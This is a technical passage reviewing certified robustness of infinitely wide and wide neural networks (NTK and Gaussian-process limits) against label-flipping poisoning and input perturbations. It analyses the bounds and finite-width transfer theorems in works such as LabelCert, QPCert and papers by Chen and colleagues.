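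A single small-$C$ SVM trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images had non-zero certified accuracy up to 1,000 label flips, or 2% of the training set. This means some test images, though not necessarily most, keep a certificate at that budget. LabelCert, by comparison, can handle a few hundred training points.

The certified model is much simpler than the networks people normally train on CIFAR-10. It is an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer and no nonlinear activation function, and it trains on features from a frozen network instead of on pixels. The frozen network was trained with SimCLR, a method that uses no labels and teaches a network to give similar outputs for altered versions of the same image.

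For a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity, the NTK is the inner product of the two inputs, up to a constant factor and, if the layers have biases, an added constant. Because the coefficients are also equal, the model scores a class by the inner product between the test image's features and the sum of the features of all training images in that class. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so on clean labels the model picks the class whose average feature vector has the largest inner product with the test image's. This helps explain how some predictions survive hundreds of label flips, since each flip changes only one of the 5,000 terms in an average.

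The certificate does not cover the feature extractor, a deep network of finite width whose training does not involve a kernel limit. Label flips cannot affect the extractor because it was trained without labels, but an attacker who altered the training images could change its features, and ScaLabelCert offers no guarantee against that.

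## How robust is the infinite-width limit to changed test inputs, and how is this certified?

A test-time attack leaves the training data alone, so the certifier can train the kernel model once and treat its coefficients as known numbers. In the infinite-width limit the output is

$$f_\infty(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n c_i\,\Theta(x,x_i),$$

where $c_i=\alpha_i y_i$ for the SVM and $c=(H^*)^{-1}y$ for kernel regression without a penalty. The attacked input $x$ enters only through the $n$ kernel values. Anyone who can bound those values over all permitted inputs can therefore bound the prediction.

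### Bounding the kernel over a ball of inputs

Chen and colleagues do this for a network with one infinitely wide ReLU layer and an attacker who may change every feature by at most $\delta$. Such a change moves the input $x_0$ by a Euclidean distance of at most $\delta\sqrt d$. The length of the attacked input then lies within $\delta\sqrt d$ of $\|x_0\|$, and its inner product with a training point $x_i$ lies within $\delta\sqrt d\,\|x_i\|$ of the original one. Together these ranges limit the cosine $u$ between $x$ and $x_i$. Written in terms of $u$, the kernel is

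$$\Theta(x,x_i)=\frac{\|x\|\,\|x_i\|}{2\pi d}\,h(u),\qquad h(u)=2u(\pi-\arccos u)+\sqrt{1-u^2},$$

and $h$ first dips and then rises as $u$ goes from $-1$ to $1$, so its extremes over any range are easy to find. The result is an interval $[\Theta_i^L,\Theta_i^U]$ for each kernel value.

If the original output is positive, the worst case combines the lowest kernel values where $c_i$ is positive with the highest ones where $c_i$ is negative:

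$$f_\infty(x)\;\ge\;\sum_{c_i>0}c_i\,\Theta_i^L+\sum_{c_i<0}c_i\,\Theta_i^U .$$

A positive right-hand side proves that no permitted input changes the class, and a binary search finds the largest $\delta$ for which the proof succeeds. For example, two training points might have coefficients $1$ and $-0.5$ and kernel values $0.8$ and $0.6$, for an output of $0.5$. If the attacker can shift each kernel value by $0.2$, the bound is $0.6-0.4=0.2$ and the prediction is certified. With shifts of $0.4$, the bound is $-0.1$ and the test is inconclusive.

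Like QPCert, this certificate is incomplete because it lets every kernel value reach its own extreme, although a single input determines all of them. The bound is loosest when large coefficients cancel. For example, if two nearly identical training points have coefficients $10$ and $-9$ and kernel values of $0.8$, the output is also $0.8$. An attack that can shift the kernel values by up to $0.05$ will change both by almost the same amount, so the output will stay near $0.75$ or above. The interval lower bound is instead $10\times0.75-9\times0.85=-0.15$.

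The bound by Chen and colleagues on the inner product is also looser than necessary. QPCert's method would limit the shift to $\delta$ times the sum of the absolute values in $x_i$. For a 784-pixel image with a fifth of the pixels at 1 and the rest at 0, that limit is $157\,\delta$, whereas their bound allows about $351\,\delta$.

These weaknesses affect how their results on handwritten zeros and ones should be interpreted. When they added a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the weights to kernel regression, the average certified radius grew from 0.000033 to 0.0010 at $\lambda=1$ and 0.026 at $\lambda=1000$, while accuracy fell only to 99.76%. The strongest penalty gave a radius more than three times that of the SVM, so the SVM's large advantage over unpenalised regression is due at least partly to its penalty rather than the hinge loss. A penalty shrinks the coefficients and makes the model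 smoother, but it also reduces the cancellation that the bound does not account for, and the experiment cannot separate these two effects. From $\lambda=100$ to $\lambda=1000$ the radius rose by only about a quarter. A very strong penalty makes the coefficients proportional to the labels, and strengthening it further rescales the output without changing its sign, so the radius has to level off.

### Interval bounds on finite networks

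Chen and colleagues argue that the kernel certificate fills a gap, because existing verification methods give worse and worse certificates as a network gets wider. They test this with interval bound propagation (IBP), which sends a range of values through the network instead of a single input. If a layer's inputs have midpoints $\mu$ and half-widths $r$, and its weight matrix is $W$ with $w$ inputs, the outputs have

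$$\mu'=\frac{1}{\sqrt w}\,W\mu,\qquad r'=\frac{1}{\sqrt w}\,|W|\,r ,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. ReLU is increasing, so it maps the two ends of a range to the two ends of the new range.

A toy network shows what happens. Let the input be a single number between $1-\delta$ and $1+\delta$, with $\delta<1$, and let each of $w$ hidden units simply copy it. Half of the output weights are $+1$ and half are $-1$, and the output layer divides by $\sqrt w$ and adds 1. The hidden units cancel exactly, so the output is 1 for every input and the network is perfectly robust. IBP doesn't register the cancellation. It assigns every hidden unit its own range of half-width $\delta$ and adds them up, which gives the output a half-width of

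$$\frac{1}{\sqrt w}\cdot w\,\delta=\sqrt w\,\delta .$$

The certificate succeeds only if $\delta<1/\sqrt w$. For the same function, the certified radius is therefore 0.5 with 4 units and 0.05 with 400 units.

Random networks behave similarly. In a two-layer ReLU network under the NTK parametrisation, a small attack of size $\delta$ can change the output at initialisation by about $\delta\sqrt{d/\pi}$, whatever the width $w$. IBP bounds this change by about $\delta\sqrt{wd}/\pi$, which is too large by a factor of $\sqrt{w/\pi}$, or about 18 at width 1,000 and 564 at width one million.

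Chen and colleagues derive the $1/\sqrt w$ rate only for the expected bounds at initialisation. The rate should also hold after training in the kernel regime, because the total distance the parameters move stays bounded as the width grows. By Cauchy–Schwarz, training then changes the half-width of the output by an amount that does not grow with $w$, which is too little to offset a term that grows as $\sqrt w$. Their measurements on zeros and ones are consistent with this. The table gives average certified radii over the correctly classified test images; all the models had 99.95% accuracy.

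| Model | Width | Bounding method | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 1,000 | IBP | 0.00727 |
| Network | 10,000 | IBP | 0.00294 |
| Network | 100,000 | IBP | 0.00097 |
| Network | 1,000,000 | IBP | 0.00031 |
| SVM with the NTK | infinite | kernel intervals | 0.00797 |

The radius should shrink by a factor of $\sqrt{10}\approx3.16$ with each tenfold increase in width. The observed factors are 2.5, 3.0 and 3.1, which agree well with the prediction at large widths.

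The table does not show that wider networks are more fragile, or that the infinite network is more robust than the finite ones. The last row uses a different bounding method from the others. If a network with a million units is close to its limit, most of the 26-fold jump between the last two rows comes from the change of method. The near agreement between the SVM and the network of width 1,000 is not evidence of transfer, since two loose bounds can coincide by accident. Comparing the robustness of finite and infinite networks would require the same method for both, or bounds tight enough that the method doesn't matter.

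### Gaussian processes and probabilistic certificates

The Gaussian-process limit of a wide Bayesian network allows a different kind of guarantee. It gives a posterior, which is a probability distribution over functions given the data, rather than one trained function. The posterior mean has the same form as kernel regression, with the Gaussian-process kernel in place of the NTK. The posterior variance at each input measures how much the sampled functions differ there.

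Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Guarantees for Bayesian Inference with Gaussian Processes*, bound the probability that a function drawn from the posterior is vulnerable. For a set $T$ of permitted inputs around $x_0$ and a threshold $\tau$, they certify that

$$P\big(\text{some } x\in T \text{ has } f(x_0)-f(x)>\tau \;\big|\; D\big)\le\varepsilon .$$

The condition covers all of $T$ at once, so it is much stronger than a statement about each input separately. In the paper's example, a function is safe at each of ten inputs with probability 0.85. If these events are independent, it is safe at all ten with probability $0.85^{10}$, or about 0.20.

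The proof splits the drop in output into the drop in the posterior mean and a random fluctuation around it. Let $M$ be the largest drop in the mean over $T$. Let $E$ be an upper limit on the expected size of the largest fluctuation, which comes from Dudley's entropy integral, a standard measure of how many distinguishable outputs a Gaussian process has over a region. What remains of the threshold is $\eta=\tau-M-E$. If $\eta$ is positive, the Borell–TIS inequality limits how far the largest fluctuation can exceed its expected size, and the probability of a violation is at most

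$$e^{-\eta^2/(2\xi)},$$

where $\xi$ is the largest variance of $f(x_0)-f(x)$ over $T$. With $\tau=1$, $M=E=0.3$ and $\xi=0.04$, the bound is $e^{-2}$, or about 14%.

To find $M$, Cardelli and colleagues use a tighter method than separate intervals. They enclose each kernel value between two linear functions of a simpler quantity, which for the ReLU kernel is the inner product $\langle x,x_i\rangle$. The bound on the mean then becomes a weighted sum of inner products with the same $x$, and the certifier optimises over $x$. This preserves some of the cancellation that the interval certificate loses. Splitting $T$ into smaller regions improves the bounds further, but the computation required can grow exponentially with the number of features.

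The experiment on handwritten digits was small, covering 14 patches in three images. It used 1,000 training images and the kernel of a network with two hidden layers. The attacker could change only one patch of an image at a time, by at most 0.05 or 0.15 per pixel. Raising this limit from 0.05 to 0.15 nearly doubled the bound on the probability for some patches but barely changed it for others.

The certificate's meaning depends on how the model makes predictions. If it predicts with the posterior mean, a bound on $M$ is a deterministic certificate. If it predicts with one function drawn from the posterior, the guarantee can fail with probability up to $\varepsilon$. Cardelli and colleagues describe their analysis as exact for Gaussian processes but approximate for fully connected networks. Neither guarantee covers a network trained by gradient descent on all its layers, whose kernel limit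 is instead the NTK model.

### The random function at the start of training

The certificates above each apply to one trained model, but several theorems address how robust lazily trained models can be in general. The most pessimistic is in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022), which studies two-layer ReLU networks with fixed output weights of $\pm1$ and inputs of length 1. Training counts as lazy here if it moves each hidden unit's weight vector by at most a constant times $1/\sqrt w$. For any given input, with high probability over the initial weights, the following holds for all networks within that range at once: a single gradient step on the input, of length proportional to $1/\sqrt d$, changes the predicted class. Therefore no choice of loss or training algorithm can produce a robust network unless the weights move further, and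 this includes adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked examples.

The output has constant size, while its gradient with respect to the input has length at least $\sqrt d/4$. Moving the input a distance $t$ against the gradient lowers a positive output by roughly $t\sqrt d/4$, provided the gradient changes little along the way. Wang and colleagues show that this condition holds for $t$ of order $1/\sqrt d$, which is far enough to make the output negative.

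This steep gradient comes from the random initial weights, and lazy training moves the weights too little to remove it. Dohmatob and Bietti (2022), in *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, similarly conclude that a network trained from a large random initialisation inherits non-robustness from that initialisation. The formulas behind the kernel certificates leave out the network's initial function, either because they assume an initial output of zero or because a penalty makes that function decay. A network that starts from an ordinary random initialisation and trains lazily without a penalty keeps its initial function, so a kernel certificate could overstate the network's robustness at any width.

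However, the theorem by Wang and colleagues covers only a narrow range of widths. For input dimension $d$, the width must be at least $d^{2.4}$ and at most a constant times $\exp(d^{0.24})$, so the theorem doesn't cover the infinite-width limit at a fixed input dimension. For images with 784 pixels, the lower limit is about 8.8 million and the upper limit is 141 times the unspecified constant. If that constant is 1, no width satisfies both conditions until the input has about three million dimensions. The theorem is best read as describing a trend. In their experiments on images of the digits 0 and 1, with 25 to 784 pixels and widths up to 100,000, the smallest perturbation that changed the prediction shrank roughly as $1/\sqrt d$.

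### When starting from zero is enough

In *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023) remove the initial function by pairing each hidden unit with a copy that has the opposite output weight. They measure robustness by the sensitivity $\|x\|\,\|\nabla f(x)\|$, roughly the change in output per unit of relative change in the input. A model counts as robust if its sensitivity stays bounded as the input dimension, the training set and the network all grow. Their inputs are centred, have length $\sqrt d$ and come from a distribution without heavy tails, and their models fit the training labels exactly.

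Under these conditions the NTK model of a two-layer network can be robust. This model is the network's linear approximation around its initial weights, with only the hidden layer trained. If the width is at least of order $n$, the number of training points, the sensitivity is at most of order

$$\log w\,\sqrt{n/w},$$

so it stays bounded once the width grows sufficiently faster than $n$. The theorem requires an even activation function, one with $\phi(-t)=\phi(t)$, such as the square. It also limits the width to a constant multiple of the input dimension. ReLU is not even, so the theorem covers neither the kernel that Chen and colleagues certify nor the infinite-width limit at a fixed dimension. Bombari and colleagues suspect that the symmetry itself matters. In their simulations the sensitivity kept falling with width for the square, whereas for the hyperbolic tangent, which is not even,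 it levelled off at a value about ten times higher.

They obtain the opposite result for random features, a model that keeps a random hidden layer fixed and trains only the output weights. Its sensitivity grows at least as fast as $n^{1/6}$, and extra width does not prevent this growth. The theorem assumes noisy labels, a smooth activation with a nonzero average slope, a width much larger than both $n$ and $d$, and a training set smaller than about $d^{3/2}$. In the infinite-width limit, random features correspond to the Gaussian-process kernel rather than the NTK. However, comparing the two theorems does not isolate the effect of training the hidden layer, because they also assume different activations and widths. In the simulations, the activation affected both models similarly. The sensitivity of random features also kept falling with width for the square activation and levelled off for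 the hyperbolic tangent.

A lack of parameters cannot explain why a very wide model is fragile. Shmalo (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, proves that a two-layer ReLU network of width $w$ that fits $n$ noisy labels must have a maximum slope of at least about $\sqrt{n/w}$, up to a logarithmic factor, for inputs spread evenly over a sphere or drawn from a normal distribution. This lower bound applies inside and outside the kernel regime and falls to zero as the width grows. Shmalo also constructs a network of width $2n$ that fits well-separated, high-dimensional data with a bounded slope, but training in the kernel regime may settle on a different fit.

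### When training stops

Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, examine the fit that training does settle on. They treat regression, where the labels are a smooth function $f^*$ plus random noise and the number of features $d$ is fixed. An attacker may move the test input by a distance of up to $r$. The adversarial risk is the average squared difference between the model's output at the worst such input and the true value at the original one. For at least two features and a true function of smoothness $s>d/2$, no method can guarantee a risk that shrinks faster than

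$$r^2+n^{-2s/(2s+d)} .$$

The first term appears because the true function may change by an amount proportional to $r$ over that distance. The second is the usual error of learning from $n$ noisy examples.

An infinitely wide ReLU network that starts from zero output and trains on the squared loss reaches this rate if training stops at time $n^{(d+1)/(2s+d)}$. Stopping early keeps the learned function smooth, much as a penalty on the network's weights would. The rate is optimal in the sense that no method improves on it by more than a constant factor, which may depend on $d$. A network that reaches it may still not be robust in absolute terms.

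Training until the model fits every label exactly gives the minimum-norm interpolant, which is kernel regression without a penalty. Hou and colleagues prove that, for normally distributed noise, this model's adversarial risk is at least a constant times $\log(n r^d)$, which grows without limit if $n r^d$ does. Here $n r^d$ is roughly the number of training points within the attacker's reach. The model reproduces the noise at each of these points, so the attacker only has to pick the noisiest. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.5, and the largest of 10,000 about 3.9, so the damage grows slowly as more points come within reach.

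Good accuracy on clean data does not guarantee robustness. Hou and colleagues consider a kernel with an added narrow spike. As the amount of data grows, the exact fit converges to the true function on clean inputs, but its adversarial risk diverges.

The condition on $n r^d$ is a serious restriction for image classifiers. With 50,000 training points and $r=0.1$, $n r^d$ is 50 in three dimensions but 0.000005 in ten. An attacker who makes small changes to an image will almost never reach another training image. The theorem also needs noisy labels, which are rare among handwritten zeros and ones. It therefore does not explain why Chen and colleagues found such a small certified radius for unpenalised kernel regression, although the two results are consistent. In simulations of the exact kernel dynamics, Hou and colleagues found that adversarial risk first fell and then rose during training,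 including on a medical dataset with ten features. They report this pattern for all their settings, including an attack budget of zero, so ordinary overfitting accounts for part of the rise.

The theorems also don't settle what happens over a long stretch of training. With ten features, 1,000 training points and a true function as smooth as the kernel naturally allows, the recommended stopping time is about 37, in units where the loss is averaged over the training points. The proof of divergence during training applies only from a time of about 63,000. Many practical stopping rules could end training between these two times.

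Certifying the early-stopped model takes no new method. For a loss averaged over $n$ points and an initial output of zero, its coefficients at time $t$ are

$$c(t)=(H^*)^{-1}\big(I-e^{-tH^*/n}\big)\,y ,$$

and the interval certificate accepts them as readily as the coefficients of a fully trained model. They are also linear in the labels, so the sorting procedure for label flips would work too. The certifier does have to use the stopping time, initial output and penalty of the network in question. Otherwise the certificate may describe a different function even at infinite width, and it can err in either direction.

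Even when these choices match, the kernel regime may be less robust than the training people actually use. When Wang and colleagues trained networks on attacked zeros and ones, those kept close to their initial weights failed almost completely, while those allowed to move slightly further withstood the same attack. A finite network could therefore be much more robust than a small certified radius for the kernel limit suggests.

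## What do the finite-width theorems guarantee?

To extend their certificates from the kernel limit to real networks, Gosch and colleagues and Sabanayagam and colleagues rely on one theoretical result. They state that the outputs of a trained network of width $w$ and its kernel limit differ by at most

$$O\!\left(\frac{\ln w}{\sqrt w}\right)$$

with a probability that approaches 1 as the width grows. Sabanayagam and colleagues put this probability at $1-\exp(-\Omega(w))$, so the chance of failure would shrink exponentially with width. The $O$ hides a constant factor that does not depend on $w$. Gosch and colleagues conclude that their certificate "translates to a high probability guarantee for sufficiently wide finite networks".

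The rate is slow. Increasing the width 100-fold, from 10,000 to one million, reduces $\ln w/\sqrt w$ less than sevenfold, from 0.092 to 0.014. Whether either value is small enough depends on the hidden constant and the certificate's margin.

### How much margin a certificate needs

Let $\gamma$ be the smallest margin that the kernel limit keeps under any permitted attack, and let $\Delta_w$ be the largest finite-width deviation over the same attacks:

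$$\gamma=\min_{(\tilde D,\tilde x)\in\mathcal A} s\,f_\infty(\tilde x;\tilde D),\qquad \Delta_w=\max_{(\tilde D,\tilde x)\in\mathcal A}\big|f_w(\tilde x;\tilde D)-f_\infty(\tilde x;\tilde D)\big| .$$

In these terms, a certificate is sure to transfer if

$$\Delta_w<\gamma .$$

LabelCert's solver already returns $\gamma$, and QPCert's returns a lower bound on it. Certifying a finite network would only require comparing this value with $\Delta_w$ instead of zero, but this needs a numerical value for $\Delta_w$, which a bound in $O$ notation does not provide.

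The inequality also shows that no single width is sufficient for every test point. The margin $\gamma$ shrinks as the attack budget approaches the certified radius and can be arbitrarily close to zero at the largest budget the certifier accepts. At any fixed width, the certificates with the smallest margins are the least reliable.

### Where the rate comes from

Both groups trace the rate to Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), *On the Linearity of Large Non-Linear Models*. Chen and colleagues restate two lemmas from that paper and use them to prove their own finite-width theorem. The argument has three steps.

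The first bounds the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters. If the Hessian is small, the network is nearly linear in its parameters. For a network with $L$ hidden layers, twice-differentiable layer functions, a linear output layer and the NTK parametrisation, the Hessian's norm is at most

$$O\!\left(\frac{R^{3L}\ln w}{\sqrt w}\right)$$

at every parameter setting within a fixed distance $R$ of the initial one, with high probability.

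In a network with one hidden layer it is easy to see why the norm is small. Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, gives the explicit bound

$$\|D^2 f\|\le\frac{1}{\sqrt w}\big(S_2\,A\,X^2+2S_1X\big),$$

where $S_1$ and $S_2$ bound the first and second derivatives of the activation function, $A$ bounds the output weights and $X$ bounds the length of the input. Each hidden unit's parameters interact only with that unit's own output weight. The Hessian therefore splits into $w$ separate blocks, and its norm is that of the largest block. For the activation $\tanh$, inputs of length at most 1 and output weights of $\pm1$, the bound is $3/\sqrt w$.

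The second step uses this to bound kernel drift. The gradient changes by at most the Hessian's norm times the distance the parameters move, so the empirical NTK changes by at most $O(R^{3L+1}\ln w/\sqrt w)$ while the parameters stay within distance $R$ of initialization.

The third step compares two training runs. The network and the kernel model follow the same equation except that the network's kernel drifts. Chen and colleagues integrate the difference over time and arrive at a deviation at a test input $x$ of

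$$O\!\left(\frac{e^{\beta\|\hat\Theta_0(X,x)\|}\,R^{3L+1}\,\rho\,n\,\ln w}{\lambda\sqrt w}\right).$$

Here $n$ is the number of training points, $\hat\Theta_0(X,x)$ lists the initial kernel values between the training points and $x$, $\rho$ is the maximum slope of the loss, $\beta$ is the maximum rate at which that slope changes, and $\lambda$ is the penalty strength. In SVM notation, $\lambda=1/C$.

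The distance $R$ has to be Euclidean, which is more restrictive than it may appear: a million output weights that each move by 1 have moved a Euclidean distance of 1,000. Zhu shows that if each hidden unit is only required to move by at most a constant amount, the Hessian's norm can grow as $\sqrt w$, because the units' contributions add up. This proof would then give an error that grows with width.

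### What the constant contains

With two hidden layers and $R=10$, the factor $R^{3L+1}$ is ten million. With 50,000 training points, kernel values of 0.5 and $\beta=1$, the exponential is about $4\cdot10^{48}$, and offsetting it would take a width of roughly $10^{97}$.

Chen and colleagues also make an error when they derive the exponential from Grönwall's inequality, which limits how fast a quantity can grow when its growth depends on its own size. They treat a coefficient that depends on the stopping time as constant. Applied correctly, the inequality gives an exponent that increases in proportion to training time, so the bound eventually becomes useless at any fixed width. The theorem also requires a finite $\beta$, which the hinge loss lacks because its slope jumps at a margin of 1. The theorem therefore does not cover the loss used in LabelCert and QPCert.

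A different argument, which is not in the papers, repairs both problems. The hinge loss is convex. Wherever the network's output on a training point is above the kernel model's, the loss therefore pushes it upwards no harder than it pushes the kernel model's output. The loss can then never drive the two apart, and only kernel drift can. If both runs start from the same output and follow the penalised training equation, then on the training points

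$$\|f_T(X)-g_T(X)\|\;\le\;\frac{\rho\sqrt n}{\lambda}\,\sqrt{\frac{\lambda_{\max}}{\lambda_{\min}}}\;\max_{t\le T}\big\|\hat\Theta_t-\hat\Theta_0\big\| ,$$

where $g$ is the kernel model and $\lambda_{\max}$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the initial kernel matrix. A similar bound holds at test inputs. The $\ln w/\sqrt w$ rate is therefore plausible for the hinge loss, with the smallest eigenvalue taking the place of the exponential. That eigenvalue is close to zero when two training inputs are nearly identical.

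In the repaired bound, the possible deviation grows in proportion to $C$, because $1/\lambda=C$. Sabanayagam and colleagues give a model-specific bound in an appendix, for graph networks with smooth activations, normalised features and parameters that stay within a fixed radius. Their bound includes the depth and the radius but not the number of training points. It has $C$ in the denominator, which looks like a slip, since they follow the derivation by Chen and colleagues, whose bound has $C$ in the numerator. Sabanayagam and colleagues say their bound is "not directly computable" because NTK researchers have not kept track of the constants, and they leave finding those constants as an open question.

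The theorem compares the network with a kernel model that uses the network's own empirical NTK at initialisation, whereas the certificates use the infinite-width NTK. The initial kernel is an average over $w$ random units, so each of its entries typically differs from its limit by order $1/\sqrt w$, and this error adds to the drift.

The theorem also assumes that the network and the kernel model start from the same output. A two-layer ReLU network under the NTK parametrisation has a random initial output with a standard deviation of about 0.71 for inputs with $\|x\|^2=d$. Even if a penalty makes this output decay as $e^{-t}$, it stays above a margin of 0.01 until about $t=4.3$. Zhu avoids the problem by pairing hidden units, as Bombari and colleagues do. Chen and colleagues subtract the initial output in their experiments.

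Finally, the Hessian argument does not cover ReLU. A ReLU unit's second derivative is zero on both sides of its kink, so the Hessian does not capture the jump in the gradient when the unit switches on or off. Bounding the drift therefore requires counting the units that switch. By a rough calculation, if every unit's weights move by an amount of order $1/\sqrt w$, a share of order $1/\sqrt w$ of the units switch, which gives the same rate as for smooth activations. If we know only that the total movement is bounded, it might be concentrated in the units closest to switching, and the share can be of order $w^{-1/3}$. At width one million, the two rates are 0.1% and 1%, before constants.

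Most of the certified graph networks use ReLU. The exceptions, the SGC and the network behind the CIFAR-10 certificates of Mohgaonkar and colleagues, have no nonlinear activation. Mohgaonkar and colleagues describe ScaLabelCert as best suited to infinite width and use another method for finite networks.

### One initialisation, many attacks

The simplest way to bound the deviation for all attacks at once is to add up the failure probabilities of the individual attacks. With 50,000 binary labels and up to 1,000 flips, there are about $10^{2127}$ possible label sets, so the failure probability for each would have to be smaller than $10^{-2127}$.

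A failure probability of $\exp(-\Omega(w))$ could be that small, but the Hessian argument does not support this bound. If the activation is curved and the output weights are normally distributed, the Hessian's norm depends on the largest output weight. The probability that this weight exceeds a multiple of $\ln w$ shrinks only as $\exp(-\text{const}\cdot\ln^2 w)$. For example, the probability that any of a million output weights exceeds $\ln w\approx13.8$ in absolute value is about $2\cdot10^{-37}$. This is negligible for one attack but far too large to cover $10^{2127}$ attacks.

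Label flipping does not require this addition, because the Hessian bound depends on the initial weights and the inputs but not on the labels. Once the bound holds for the training inputs and the test input, one only has to show that training stays within the same distance $R$ for every permitted set of labels.

Zhu's theorem for the squared loss provides a bound of this kind. Each hidden unit moves by at most a constant times

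$$\frac{\sqrt n\,\|y\|}{\lambda_0\sqrt w},$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width kernel matrix. The labels enter only through the length of the vector $y$, which is $\sqrt n$ for every choice of $\pm1$ labels. The random event in the theorem involves only the initial kernel matrix. One successful initialisation therefore covers all relabellings, although Zhu does not discuss attacks.

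Changes to the features are harder to handle because the attacker chooses from a continuum of inputs. This causes little difficulty for the drift part of the argument when the network is smooth and has one hidden layer. The explicit Hessian bound above depends on the input only through its length, so it applies to all inputs up to that length at once. For the initial kernel, the usual way to cover all pairs of inputs is to prove that the kernel is close to its limit on a fine grid and use continuity between grid points.

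The grid has to be large. In the Cora-MLb experiments each node has 384 features, so for a network that ignores the graph, a kernel entry depends on 768 numbers. Dividing each feature's range into 1,000 steps gives $1000^{768}$ grid points, or about $e^{5305}$. If the probability of an error larger than $\epsilon$ at a grid point is $e^{-cw\epsilon^2}$ for width $w$ and some constant $c$, the width must exceed about $5305/(c\,\epsilon^2)$, which is 53 million divided by $c$ for an error of 0.01. In a graph network each kernel entry depends on the features of whole neighbourhoods, so the grid must be even larger.

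An attacker who changes features can also reduce the smallest eigenvalue. Moving two training inputs onto the same point makes that eigenvalue zero, so any bound that divides by it becomes infinite. The hinge-loss argument can be adapted to avoid the eigenvalue, but the rate then falls from roughly $w^{-1/2}$ to roughly $w^{-1/4}$. The finite-width claim is therefore weaker for QPCert than for the two label-flipping certificates, even though the papers use the same formula for both kinds of attack.

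### Weight decay on the last layer

These arguments all require the parameters to stay within a bounded distance of their initial values. The penalty in the training loss, which turns the kernel model into an SVM, appears to violate this requirement. The following calculation is not in the papers.

Consider a network with one hidden layer and output weights $v_1,\dots,v_w$, drawn from a standard normal distribution and divided by $\sqrt w$ in the output. Its empirical NTK has two parts:

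$$\hat\Theta(x,x')=\underbrace{\frac1w\sum_{j}\sigma_j(x)\,\sigma_j(x')}_{\text{output layer}}\;+\;\underbrace{\frac{\langle x,x'\rangle}{d}\cdot\frac1w\sum_j v_j^2\,\sigma_j'(x)\,\sigma_j'(x')}_{\text{hidden layer}},$$

where $\sigma_j(x)$ is the output of hidden unit $j$ and $\sigma_j'(x)$ is the slope of its activation function. The vector of output weights has length about $\sqrt w$ at the start. If the penalty acts on it strongly enough to produce the term $-f_t(x)$ in the training equation, it shrinks every output weight in proportion to $e^{-t}$. The weights then move a distance of about $(1-e^{-t})\sqrt w$, which no fixed $R$ can contain. Because the hidden-layer part of the kernel contains $v_j^2$, it shrinks as $e^{-2t}$.

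Greater width does not help, because every weight shrinks by the same factor at any width. Stopping early doesn't help either, because the factor $e^{-t}$ that removes the initial output and lets the model approach the SVM solution also shrinks the output weights. By the time training has converged, only the output-layer part of the kernel remains, which is the Gaussian-process kernel. Chen and colleagues note that an infinitely wide network with this loss becomes an SVM with that kernel if only its last layer is trained. According to this calculation, training all the layers leads to the same model.

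The two kernels can give different predictions. For a two-layer ReLU network, two inputs of equal length at right angles have an NTK similarity of 0.159, relative to the similarity of an input with itself. Under the Gaussian-process kernel the figure is 0.318. Suppose the training set contains a copy of the test input, labelled $+1$, and five inputs at right angles to it, labelled $-1$. If $C$ is small enough to make all coefficients equal, the NTK score is proportional to $1-5\times0.159=0.20$ and the prediction is $+1$. With the other kernel the score is $1-5\times0.318=-0.59$ and the prediction is $-1$. During training, the infinitely wide network's output is

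$$f_t(x)=(1-e^{-t})\,C\sum_i y_i\big(\Theta_{\text{out}}(x,x_i)+e^{-t}\,\Theta_{\text{hid}}(x,x_i)\big),$$

where $\Theta_{\text{out}}$ and $\Theta_{\text{hid}}$ are the limits of the two parts of the kernel. In the example this output starts out positive and changes sign at $t\approx0.52$.

Chen and colleagues define the penalty differently, applying it to $W=v/\sqrt w$, whose length stays bounded as the width $w$ grows. They observe that the penalty's derivative with respect to the original weights vanishes in the limit. Their definition doesn't give an SVM with the NTK, whether gradient descent updates $v$ or $W$. If it updates $v$, the penalty contributes only $-f_t(x)/w$ to the training equation. This term also vanishes in the limit, so the infinitely wide network trains on the hinge loss with no penalty. If it updates $W$ directly, the penalty keeps its full strength, but the output-layer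 part of the kernel grows in proportion to $w$ while the hidden-layer part doesn't.

The same difficulty appears in the convergence proof by Chen and colleagues, which takes gradients with respect to $W$ and assumes that the smallest eigenvalue of the empirical NTK stays above $2/C$. The algebra in their Lemma D.1 then implies that the total loss falls to zero at least as fast as $e^{-2t}$, which is stronger than the result they state. The total loss includes $\tfrac12\|W\|^2$, so the output weights must shrink to zero while the outputs on the training points still reach a margin of 1. This is possible only if the hidden activations grow without limit. Since the penalty does not cover the hidden layers, a ReLU network can always reduce it by scaling those layers up and the output layer down. The lemma's assumption and bounded movement therefore cannot both hold indefinitely.

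A short training run might not reveal any of this. In their comparison of a network with an SVM, Chen and colleagues used a penalty coefficient of 0.001. A full-strength penalty with that coefficient would take about 1,000 units of time, or 10,000 steps at their learning rate of 0.1, to shrink the output weights to 37% of their initial size.

The certificates remain exact for the SVM. What changes is which network has that SVM as its limit. One suitable choice is a penalty on the squared distance of all parameters from their initial values, $\tfrac12\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$. The linearised network with zero initial output is then exactly an SVM with the NTK. This penalty also bounds the movement. The initial loss is $Cn$ whatever the labels, and training never increases it, so

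$$\|\theta_t-\theta_0\|\le\sqrt{2Cn}$$

for every poisoned dataset of the same size. With 50,000 training points, $C=1$ allows a distance of 316. With $C=0.00004$, the order of magnitude that ScaLabelCert needs at this scale, the distance is at most 2, so the network stays closer to its kernel limit.

### How wide is wide enough?

Zhu provides numbers for one version of the theory by writing the standard convergence proof in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, and keeping all the constants explicit. The proof covers a network with one hidden layer, a smooth, bounded activation, fixed biases and paired units, trained with the squared loss. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the network's squared training error falls at least as fast as $e^{-\lambda_0t/2}$.

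The theorem needs two width conditions. One makes the initial kernel matrix close enough to its limit, and the other keeps it there during training. The second requires a width of order

$$\frac{n^3\|y\|^2}{\lambda_0^4},$$

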